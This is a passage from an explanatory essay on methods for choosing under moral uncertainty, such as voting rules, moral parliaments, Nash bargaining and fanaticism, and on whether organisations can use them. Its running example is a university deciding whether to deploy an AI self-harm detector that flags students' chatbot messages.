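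Other voting systems compare the options in pairs and choose any that would beat each of the others. MacAskill and colleagues reject these systems because becoming more confident in a view can lead to a choice that is worse on that view, which never happens under the Borda Rule. In one of their examples, a military commander raises her credence in a strict view about killing from 1/16 to 1/4, and the result under a popular pairwise method changes to an option that is worse on the strict view than the original choice.

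On some moral views, certain options can't be compared, so a voting rule has no ranking of them to use. In the worst case, someone with even a tiny credence in a view on which nothing can be compared would be unable to compare anything.

### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. He offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and Newberry and Ord later developed it. The head of student services' parliament would have 60 delegates for welfare and 40 for privacy. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

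Without a deal, flagging everyone would have a 60% chance of winning and flagging no one a 40% chance. On the welfare view, this lottery is worth 60, the same as the opt-in. On the privacy view, it is worth −60, much worse than the opt-in's −10. The privacy delegates therefore have good reason to offer a small concession. The parliament would probably agree on the opt-in with an added safety measure, such as a human response to explicit suicide plans.

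Newberry and Ord suggest that the option with the most votes should win, but that the imaginary delegates should believe a lottery will decide. If they knew the most popular option would win, the 60 welfare delegates would have no reason to compromise.

The parliament's decisions can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three views are equally likely. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Making such choices one at a time can produce a series of decisions that every view ranks below some other series. Considering all of life's decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could do it. Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that fully specifying the ideal parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

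### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a fallback, which stands for what happens if the views fail to agree. No option may leave either view worse off than the fallback. Among the rest, the formula selects the one that maximises

(*W* − *w*)^0.6 × (*P* − *p*)^0.4

where *W* and *P* are an option's welfare and privacy scores, and *w* and *p* are the fallback's. The powers are the two credences. Lotteries between options are allowed. Multiplying all the privacy scores by *k* makes no difference, because the fallback's score changes in proportion, so nobody needs an exchange rate.

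But someone has to choose the fallback, and in the student-support case each of three natural candidates gives a different answer.

| Fallback | Welfare score | Privacy score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university does nothing | 0 | 0 | Flag no one |
| Each view gets its worst score | 0 | −100 | Opt-in |
| A lottery decides which view to follow | 60 | −60 | One-third flag everyone, two-thirds opt-in |

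If the fallback is to do nothing, any flagging is worse than the fallback on the privacy view, so the formula rules out flagging even if her credence in that view is only 1%. That is a strong reason not to use this fallback, however natural it seems.

The mixture in the last row flags everyone with probability *t* and uses the opt-in otherwise. Its gain over the fallback is 40*t* on the welfare view and 50 − 90*t* on the privacy view. The formula gives (40*t*)^0.6 × (50 − 90*t*)^0.4, which is largest when *t* is one-third.

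The university could carry this out by rolling a die and flagging everyone if it showed a one or a two. If the scores rise in proportion to the number of students, it could instead flag everyone in a third of its departments and use the opt-in elsewhere, and the formula would rate the two plans equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback of the formula, because people who like to compromise between their moral views usually prefer an actual compromise to a gamble on the whole policy.

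The result also depends on whether someone considers decisions separately or together. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She thinks two moral views are equally likely to be right. On a utilitarian view, the donation matters far more than the killing, and the money should go to preventing extinction. On a common-sense view, the ban on killing matters far more, and the money should go to homeless people. If Jenny uses the worst-score fallback and considers the choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, so each view prevails on the choice that matters more under that view. If she considers them separately, she tosses a coin for each.

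Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a form of bargaining in which a person's resources are divided among moral views in proportion to her credence in each. Someone who was 60% confident in one cause and 40% in another could divide her donations 60:40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would usually send everything to one cause, unless extra money did less and less good there. Division is easier with money than with a policy. The university could divide a mental health budget this way, but not the decision about whether to scan one student's messages.

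In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness that puts the moral views on a common scale. By the time their paper appeared in a journal in 2024, they considered the question open.

### The price of refusing to compare

Gustafsson's reason for abandoning My Favourite Theory also applies to most of its rivals. Suppose the head of student services has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral views. She knows she will soon read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which one. She will then choose between a bold policy, which scores 5 on the newly favoured view and 1 on the other, and a compromise, which scores 4 on both.

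My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule and equal variance all lead her to choose the bold policy, because with only two options they amount to following the more likely view. If the welfare view is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument will favour it. On that view, always choosing the bold policy is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always compromising is worth 4. The figures are the same if the privacy view is true. Her plan is worse whichever view is right, and she can work this out in advance without comparing one view's scores with the other's.

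She could commit to compromising at the start, but Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new argument when it arrived, which does not seem conscientious. Bargaining with the worst-score fallback does a little better than the other methods because it chooses the bold policy only 60% of the time, but the plan is then worth 3.64, which is still less than 4.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as she keeps the same exchange rate throughout. If a point is worth the same on both views, for example, she will always compromise. Gustafsson concludes that the method may be the best available even though the exchange rate is partly arbitrary. This seems a good reason to choose a rate openly and keep to it, but it doesn't show which rate to choose.

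### When a tiny credence takes over

Expected choiceworthiness has another weakness, which philosophers call fanaticism. A view that someone barely believes can dominate their decision if the stakes on that view are high enough. Suppose the head of student services gives a credence of 0.001 to a view on which any automated scanning of private messages is an atrocity, even with consent. On that view, both forms of flagging score −100,000. Weighted by her credence, this takes 100 points off each of them, so the opt-in falls from 32 to about −68 and flagging no one becomes the highest-scoring option.

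She could easily also have a tiny credence in the opposite extreme view, that failing to look for suicidal students is the atrocity. The two views could cancel out only if their credences and stakes happened to match, and she can hardly estimate any of these numbers. If both wrongs were infinitely bad, every option would have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity and the method could not rank them.

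Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example based on animal welfare. Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10 billion billion of them are alive at any time, so even a very small chance that they suffer leads her to devote almost all her time and money to helping them. Some people find this absurd. Others would answer that Heiyau is right if the numbers are correct, and that her conclusion seems absurd only because people are bad at imagining such quantities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not think such fanaticism is clearly a fault.

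Those who do consider it a fault have several possible repairs:

- **Ignore small credences.** She could disregard any view below 1%. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and whether a view survives it can depend on how finely she divides it, just as with My Favourite Theory.
- **Equalise the variance.** The atrocity view would then have almost no effect, because its huge scores would shrink to the same spread as everyone else's. If it were true that far more was at stake on that view, the method would ignore this too.
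- **Use a parliament.** One delegate in a thousand cannot gain more votes by caring more. The cost is that choices can go round in circles.
- **Bargain.** This usually limits the influence of unlikely views, but with the wrong fallback it gives them a veto.

Every method for choosing under moral uncertainty may be flawed. Nick Beckstead showed in 2013 that any method for handling uncertainty about facts has at least one of three defects, and Newberry and Ord expect the same to hold for moral uncertainty. The method may be reckless, so that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate the choice; timid, so that it rules out even an arbitrarily large increase in a possible gain if that makes the gain slightly less likely; or inconsistent, so that it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

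The head of student services can at least check whether fanaticism affects her decision. With a credence of 0.001 in the atrocity view, the opt-in remains the best option unless flagging scores below about −32,000 on that view, which is 320 times as bad as the score for flagging everyone on the ordinary privacy view. If she can't explain why anyone should think flagging is that bad, she has reason to doubt the score before she gives up the method.

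## Can an organisation use theories of moral uncertainty?

Philosophers designed methods of choosing under moral uncertainty for an individual who has her own beliefs and answers for her own choice. A university or company has to deal with many people's beliefs, and it usually imposes the risk on someone else. Some philosophers think even an individual should ignore these methods and simply do what is right.

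### Should moral doubt count at all?

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two people who are almost sure they are doing nothing wrong. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle, which probably holds sweetener but may hold arsenic. Martha is about to eat a steak. She has studied the arguments and is nearly certain that eating meat is permissible, but it may be seriously wrong. Weatherson thinks Carla would act wrongly by using the bottle, even if it turned out to hold sweetener. But he thinks Martha does nothing wrong by ignoring her doubt if eating meat is in fact permissible.

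Weatherson thinks the difference lies in their motives. Carla would leave the syrup out because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so her only motive for refusing the steak would be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this motive a fetish. On this view, good people care about honesty, fairness and their children, not about rightness in the abstract.

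In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that if people should act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view does as she should and deserves no blame. Harman's counterexample is a gang member who sincerely believes that loyalty requires her to kill an innocent member of a rival gang. She knows that she is killing an innocent person, and Harman thinks that is enough to make her blameworthy.

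In another of Harman's cases, Bob has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. After hearing some speeches about the place of women, he thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If he weighed what is at stake under each moral view, he might have to break his promise. Harman thinks Bob's daughter would be right to resent that.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that Martha can care about the cow itself, only less than if she were sure its interests mattered. Similarly, a medical review board unsure how to weigh patients' autonomy against their wellbeing can be moved by concern for both rather than by an abstract wish to be right. Members of the university panel deciding about the self-harm detector likewise wonder whether scanning would betray a confidence, or whether leaving the detector off would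 abandon someone in danger. Weatherson allows such doubts to count, since he accepts that people can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman that someone in doubt needs to know what would be her best attempt at acting well, and "follow the correct moral view" doesn't tell her that. He also argues that the view about women should be weighed by how likely it really is, which he puts at about zero, and not by Bob's own credence in it. This deals with Bob, but it leaves an organisation with a further problem. If a reviewer's confidence in a prejudice doesn't give it weight, someone has to judge which moral views deserve weight, and people will disagree about that too.

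### The dean and his committee

Weatherson also discusses an example by the philosopher Dan Moller that is closer to an organisation's position. The dean of a medical school asks a ten-member ethics committee about two research plans. Plan A would save the dean a little paperwork, but four members think it would be a moral catastrophe. All ten consider plan B permissible.

Weatherson agrees that the dean should not simply pick plan A, but he denies that moral risk is the reason. A dean has a duty to reflect his school's policies and viewpoints, so ignoring an advisory committee is bad practice whatever his own view. The four objectors also probably know something about plan A's effects, in which case the dean faces an ordinary factual risk. If everyone agreed about the effects and the four merely preferred Kant's ethics to the dean's, Weatherson would tell the dean to disregard their objection.

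The university could adopt the first part of this advice by asking anyone who objects what they know. A counsellor may oppose the detector because she has seen students withdraw after an unexpected call, and that is evidence the whole panel can use. The second part is harder to follow because an administrator who dismisses the students' union's view of privacy as bad philosophy may be mistaken, and students bear the consequences.

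Weatherson mainly criticises the argument that people should choose a certainly permissible option over one that might be wrong. He notes that public policy rarely offers such a safe option. The university doesn't have one either, so a rule of moral caution would not tell the panel what to do, even if Weatherson is wrong about Martha.

### Doubt about the method

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right may also be unsure how to handle that doubt. In one of Weatherson's examples, a person divides her credence among three moral views, and an action has a negative score under any view that forbids it.

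| Option | View X (50%) | View Y (10%) | View Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

Ted Lockhart would advise her to choose B, the option most likely to be permissible. Sepielli would advise D, which has the highest expected value. (Weatherson prints −2 for D, but his figures give −1, which doesn't change the ranking.) She can't decide between the two methods, so she avoids whatever either of them ranks last and ends up with C. But she could doubt that rule too, and would then need another rule to handle that doubt. In fact, the right option is A, which she had dismissed as horrible.

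Weatherson concludes that every theorist eventually holds people to a standard they may sincerely reject, so that standard might as well be what is really valuable. But the panel members disagree about what that is, so they can't act on this conclusion. An organisation can stop the regress by adopting a decision procedure before anyone knows whom it will favour. That doesn't prove the procedure is right, but people who lose under it have less reason to suspect that someone chose it to defeat them.

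### Whose beliefs count?

Van de Poel points out that expected choiceworthiness assumes a single decision-maker. A panel could try to act as one by averaging its members' credences, but then the result may depend on who sits on it.

With the head of student services' scores, the opt-in ranks first when credence in the welfare view is between about 14% and 69%. Suppose each counsellor has 90% credence in that view and each student representative has 20%. A panel of two counsellors and two students would have an average credence of 55% and choose the opt-in. A panel of three counsellors and one student would average 72.5% and flag everyone. Whoever appoints the panel could therefore decide the policy by choosing its members, even if the scores stayed the same.

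The students also have a claim to be heard because they bear the risk. Requiring all 20,000 to consent would let any one of them block the feature for everyone. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that such a rule for collective risks would produce a "society of stalemates".

Other tests that van de Poel collects give people some protection without a veto. One is that whoever imposes a risk must not have arbitrary power over the safe options open to those who bear it. The university would do better on this test if students could use the chatbot without being scanned and could challenge a flag. Another is that a risk is acceptable to the extent that someone can reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. A counsellor can often repair the harm of a wrong flag, but nobody can repair a death that a flag might have prevented.

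Students bear risks whether the detector is on or off. Those most likely to be wrongly flagged may attend a union meeting in large numbers, but a student who is thinking of suicide is unlikely to speak there. The panel could hear from students who have recovered from a crisis and take anonymous evidence from others.

### Is disagreement the same as doubt?

If the counsellors and the students' union are each sure of their own view, it is not obvious that a theory of moral uncertainty applies to their dispute. Robinson explores the problem by imagining an all-purpose AI system that has to make decisions for people who disagree about morality. She describes three ways it could respond:

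- **A moral solution** applies a moral principle and mostly ignores who believes what.
- **A compromise solution** uses people's views as inputs to a fair settlement, for example by voting.
- **An epistemic solution** treats their views as evidence of what is right, then applies a method for moral uncertainty.

The second and third could both lead the university to choose the opt-in, but they differ in what would make it change that decision. Suppose 500 students sign a petition that they all copied from one website. In a vote, the petition would count as 500 votes, but as evidence it may amount to little more than one argument, because the students didn't reach their conclusion independently.

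Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest. Picking one theory is risky, and looking for a principle everyone accepts fails when there isn't one. But she finds neither of the other two better in general. Voting may be no better for finding moral truths than for finding the laws of physics. Treating beliefs as evidence is also difficult, because people who disagree about morality often disagree about what counts as good moral evidence.

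People can also disagree about which solution to use. In Robinson's example, they dispute whether the law should require seatbelts, and also whether to settle that dispute by compromise. The AI system might treat their views on the second question as evidence, conclude that compromise is best, and then choose a small fine for not wearing a belt. However many layers of disagreement there are, the system has to start with some method, which here is treating people's views as evidence.

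She suggests starting wherever the moral risk is lowest, considering both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. That risk depends a lot on the quality of the information. For example, a compromise based on healthcare preferences that software inferred from people's Amazon purchases could be riskier than careful use of moral philosophers' views as evidence.

This is sensible advice for when evidence is poor, but it helps less when people disagree about which mistake would be worse, as the counsellors and the union do. Robinson also deliberately sets aside the question of whose views count and assumes that everyone affected has equal weight. A university would have to settle that question before following the advice.

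### Fair procedures instead of the true theory

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task in aligning AI with human values is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to identify the true moral theory. Otherwise, whoever builds the system may impose their values on everyone else. Gabriel suggested several ways to find such principles. One is to build on human rights, if people around the world already broadly agree about them. Another is to use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society.

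Suppose students judge the detector from behind the veil. Those who want the best result on average would compare total benefits with total harms. Rawls thought people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off. If the worst-off person is the suicidal student whom nobody noticed, that is a reason to flag everyone even if the wrong flags do more harm in total.

The veil therefore doesn't settle the case. Robinson makes this objection to hypothetical agreements in general, because people can dispute both what someone would choose behind the veil and how much that choice should matter. But the exercise does exclude some bad reasons, such as the supplier's interest in sales or an administrator's fear of bad publicity.

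Under Gabriel's approach, the panel has to show the students' union that the procedure gave its objection a fair hearing, instead of proving that the welfare view is truer than the privacy view. Outsiders can more easily check whether a hearing was fair than which view is truer.

### Why a board is not one mind

Even a fair vote can leave an organisation with contradictory views. Suppose three reviewers agree that the university should deploy the detector only if the benefit is real and the intrusion is acceptable. They vote on each condition and on whether to deploy it.

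| Reviewer | Is the benefit real? | Is the intrusion acceptable? | Should the university deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority votes accept both conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting included, can accept every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members equally, treat all questions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers.

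If the panel votes only on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it deploys the detector against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the detector even though a majority disagrees with each possible reason to reject it. A chair who can see how the members are leaning could therefore get the answer she wants by choosing which questions to put to the vote.

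Replacing votes with credences helps only partly. Suppose one reviewer gives each condition a 90% chance of being true, another gives each 10%, and both treat the conditions as independent. The first reviewer then puts the chance that both are true at 81%, and the second puts it at 1%. The panel gets 41% if it averages these two figures, but 25% if it first averages the credences for each condition (50% each) and then multiplies. The members need to agree in advance which calculation to use.

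The university could require the panel to vote on the conditions as well as the conclusion, and to discuss the case again if the results contradict each other. The second and third reviewers would then discover that they oppose the detector for different reasons, which a single vote on deployment would not show. Better evidence of benefit might persuade the third, while the second would want a less intrusive design.

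### Can the organisation explain its decision?

Van de Poel's main objection to expected choiceworthiness is that it doesn't adequately justify imposing a risk on others. Whoever imposes the risk should be able to give moral reasons for it, such as that those affected consented or that everyone benefits. If a government ordered a lockdown and explained only that this option had the highest expected choiceworthiness, it would sound technocratic, and few people would be satisfied.

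People accept purely procedural justifications for some decisions, such as who governs after an election, but elections have a democratic legitimacy that one official's credences lack. The official would also have to defend the choice of method, because it can change the decision. Van de Poel applied six decision rules to an official who is unsure how to weigh overall welfare, protection of the vulnerable, and liberty. With the official's beliefs unchanged, two rules favoured a full lockdown, two favoured a partial lockdown, one favoured no lockdown, and the sixth tied between a full lockdown and none.

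The objection about justification is strong against a bare number, but sometimes people can give the reasons behind the number. The opt-in did well in the earlier calculation because it keeps much of the safety benefit while avoiding most of the wrong to students' privacy. A university could give its students that reason. If nobody on the panel can explain a result this way, the panel shouldn't rely on it.

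Van de Poel also questions whether moral views are always rivals. The welfare and privacy views may each describe something that matters, in which case the head of student services has to weigh one against the other and isn't uncertain about which is true. Robinson points out that weighing two values and being uncertain between them can lead to the same choice. Someone who values both health and taste will order a meal that does reasonably well on each, and so will someone who thinks only one of them matters but doesn't know which. The explanations for the choice differ, though, and "We take both your safety and your privacy seriously" is a better answer to a student than "we are 60% sure that your privacy doesn't matter in itself".

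Van de Poel suggests deliberation rather than a formula, perhaps using Hansson's technique of hypothetical retrospection. The panel imagines several ways the decision might turn out, looks back from each, and asks whether the decision would still seem acceptable on every credible moral view.

For example, if the university flags everyone, a student might give up on counselling after learning that software reported her song lyrics, and staff would have to admit that the opening screen had promised her privacy. If it flags no one, a student might die after telling the chatbot exactly what she planned to do, and staff would have to admit that they could have arranged for someone to respond.

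Combining an opt-in, direct offers of help and a human response to explicit plans avoids both of these outcomes. But a student who never opted in and only hinted at her despair could still die, and some staff would find that unacceptable. Van de Poel concedes that every option may have an unacceptable outcome, and that the panel may then have to look for the least unacceptable one. The panel would then be comparing stakes across moral views again, which he wanted to avoid.

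### Vague terms and political choices

*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness from words such as "safe". It distinguishes three responses to vagueness, each favouring a different kind of feedback. The phrase "sign of self-harm" can illustrate all three.

| What someone thinks vagueness is | What she would do about "sign of self-harm" | What this leaves open |
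|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a boundary that really exists | Collect more data on how people classify messages | Whose classifications the software should copy |
| A result of values that no single scale can capture | Refuse to let software classify despair | What happens to students who need help |
| A matter of what a community agrees to mean | Adjust the definition until results are fair across groups | Which groups and which measure of fairness |

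An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. It wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. Amazon was judging the software by how it had told customers to use it, while the ACLU was judging it by what might happen to the public if the police used it differently. A more accurate test would not have shown which standard should apply.

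Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should open channels for dissent at every stage, from stating the problem to running the finished system. People need to be able to leave the system without a penalty ("exit") and to propose changes and have someone consider them ("voice"). If disagreement persists, not building the system should remain an option.

Exit would mean that a student at the university who refuses scanning can still ask the chatbot about her fees. Voice could mean that students help decide how the software treats bleak jokes and that the university publishes its replies to their suggestions. Both are practical improvements on leaving the definition to the supplier's engineers.

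Deliberation has limits too. Robinson observes that it may create agreement or leave people better informed, but if they still disagree, they need another method to reach a decision. The formal work is also still useful, because without the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, students might not know what they were arguing about.

### Settling a hard choice by commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang has another explanation for why some choices stay hard after people have all the facts. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not equal either. If two options were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find that an extra $100 a year for the lawyer does not make law the better choice, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

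Chang believes that when options are on a par, people can create a reason to choose one by committing themselves to something it stands for. For example, a person who commits to being a musician becomes someone for whom music is better, rather than discovering that it already was.

The panel can try the same test. Suppose most members find it hard to choose between flagging everyone and the opt-in, and the supplier then cuts wrong flags from 995 to 950. If the members still find the choice just as hard, they probably didn't consider the options exactly equal. But the test can't show whether the options are on a par or whether the members don't know which is better. If they might find out by running a trial, they should do so before committing to either option.

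If the options are on a par, the university could commit itself to being a place that never searches private messages without permission. For this to be more than a slogan, the university would have to pay for enough counsellors to meet students who ask for help, and refuse a later offer to scan the same messages for cheating. It also couldn't use a commitment to excuse a clearly worse option, such as scanning everyone while the opening screen promises privacy.

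Applying Chang's idea to organisations raises a harder problem. She was describing an individual who commits herself, whereas a university that commits to privacy does so partly at the expense of students it might have saved. Dobbe and colleagues extend her account to groups with different interests and unequal power, and they accept that the choice then becomes political. The university's commitment will carry more authority if students help make it and can later revise it.

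### Organisations that have used explicit moral weights

Robinson and van de Poel cite no organisation that has assigned credences to moral theories and used them to decide whether to deploy an AI system. The closest example in Robinson's paper is a project by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which software matches donors with patients. The researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority, combined the answers into numerical weights, and used those weights to modify a matching algorithm, which they tested only in simulations.

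Outside AI, the charity evaluator GiveWell has for years published explicit moral weights, which it uses to compare outcomes such as preventing a young child's death and doubling a poor family's income. For its 2020 weights, it drew on surveys of its donors, its staff, and people in Kenya and Ghana similar to those its charities help, and gave the donors' answers the most weight. These weights measure how much different outcomes matter, not how likely different moral theories are to be true. The surveys could not settle whose opinions should count or by how much, so GiveWell had to decide that itself.

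GiveWell compares charities repeatedly, so one set of weights can keep many decisions consistent. A university that chooses a detector once has less to gain from a full set of weights. It could still publish how many wrong flags it would accept for each correct one, so that students could challenge that number.
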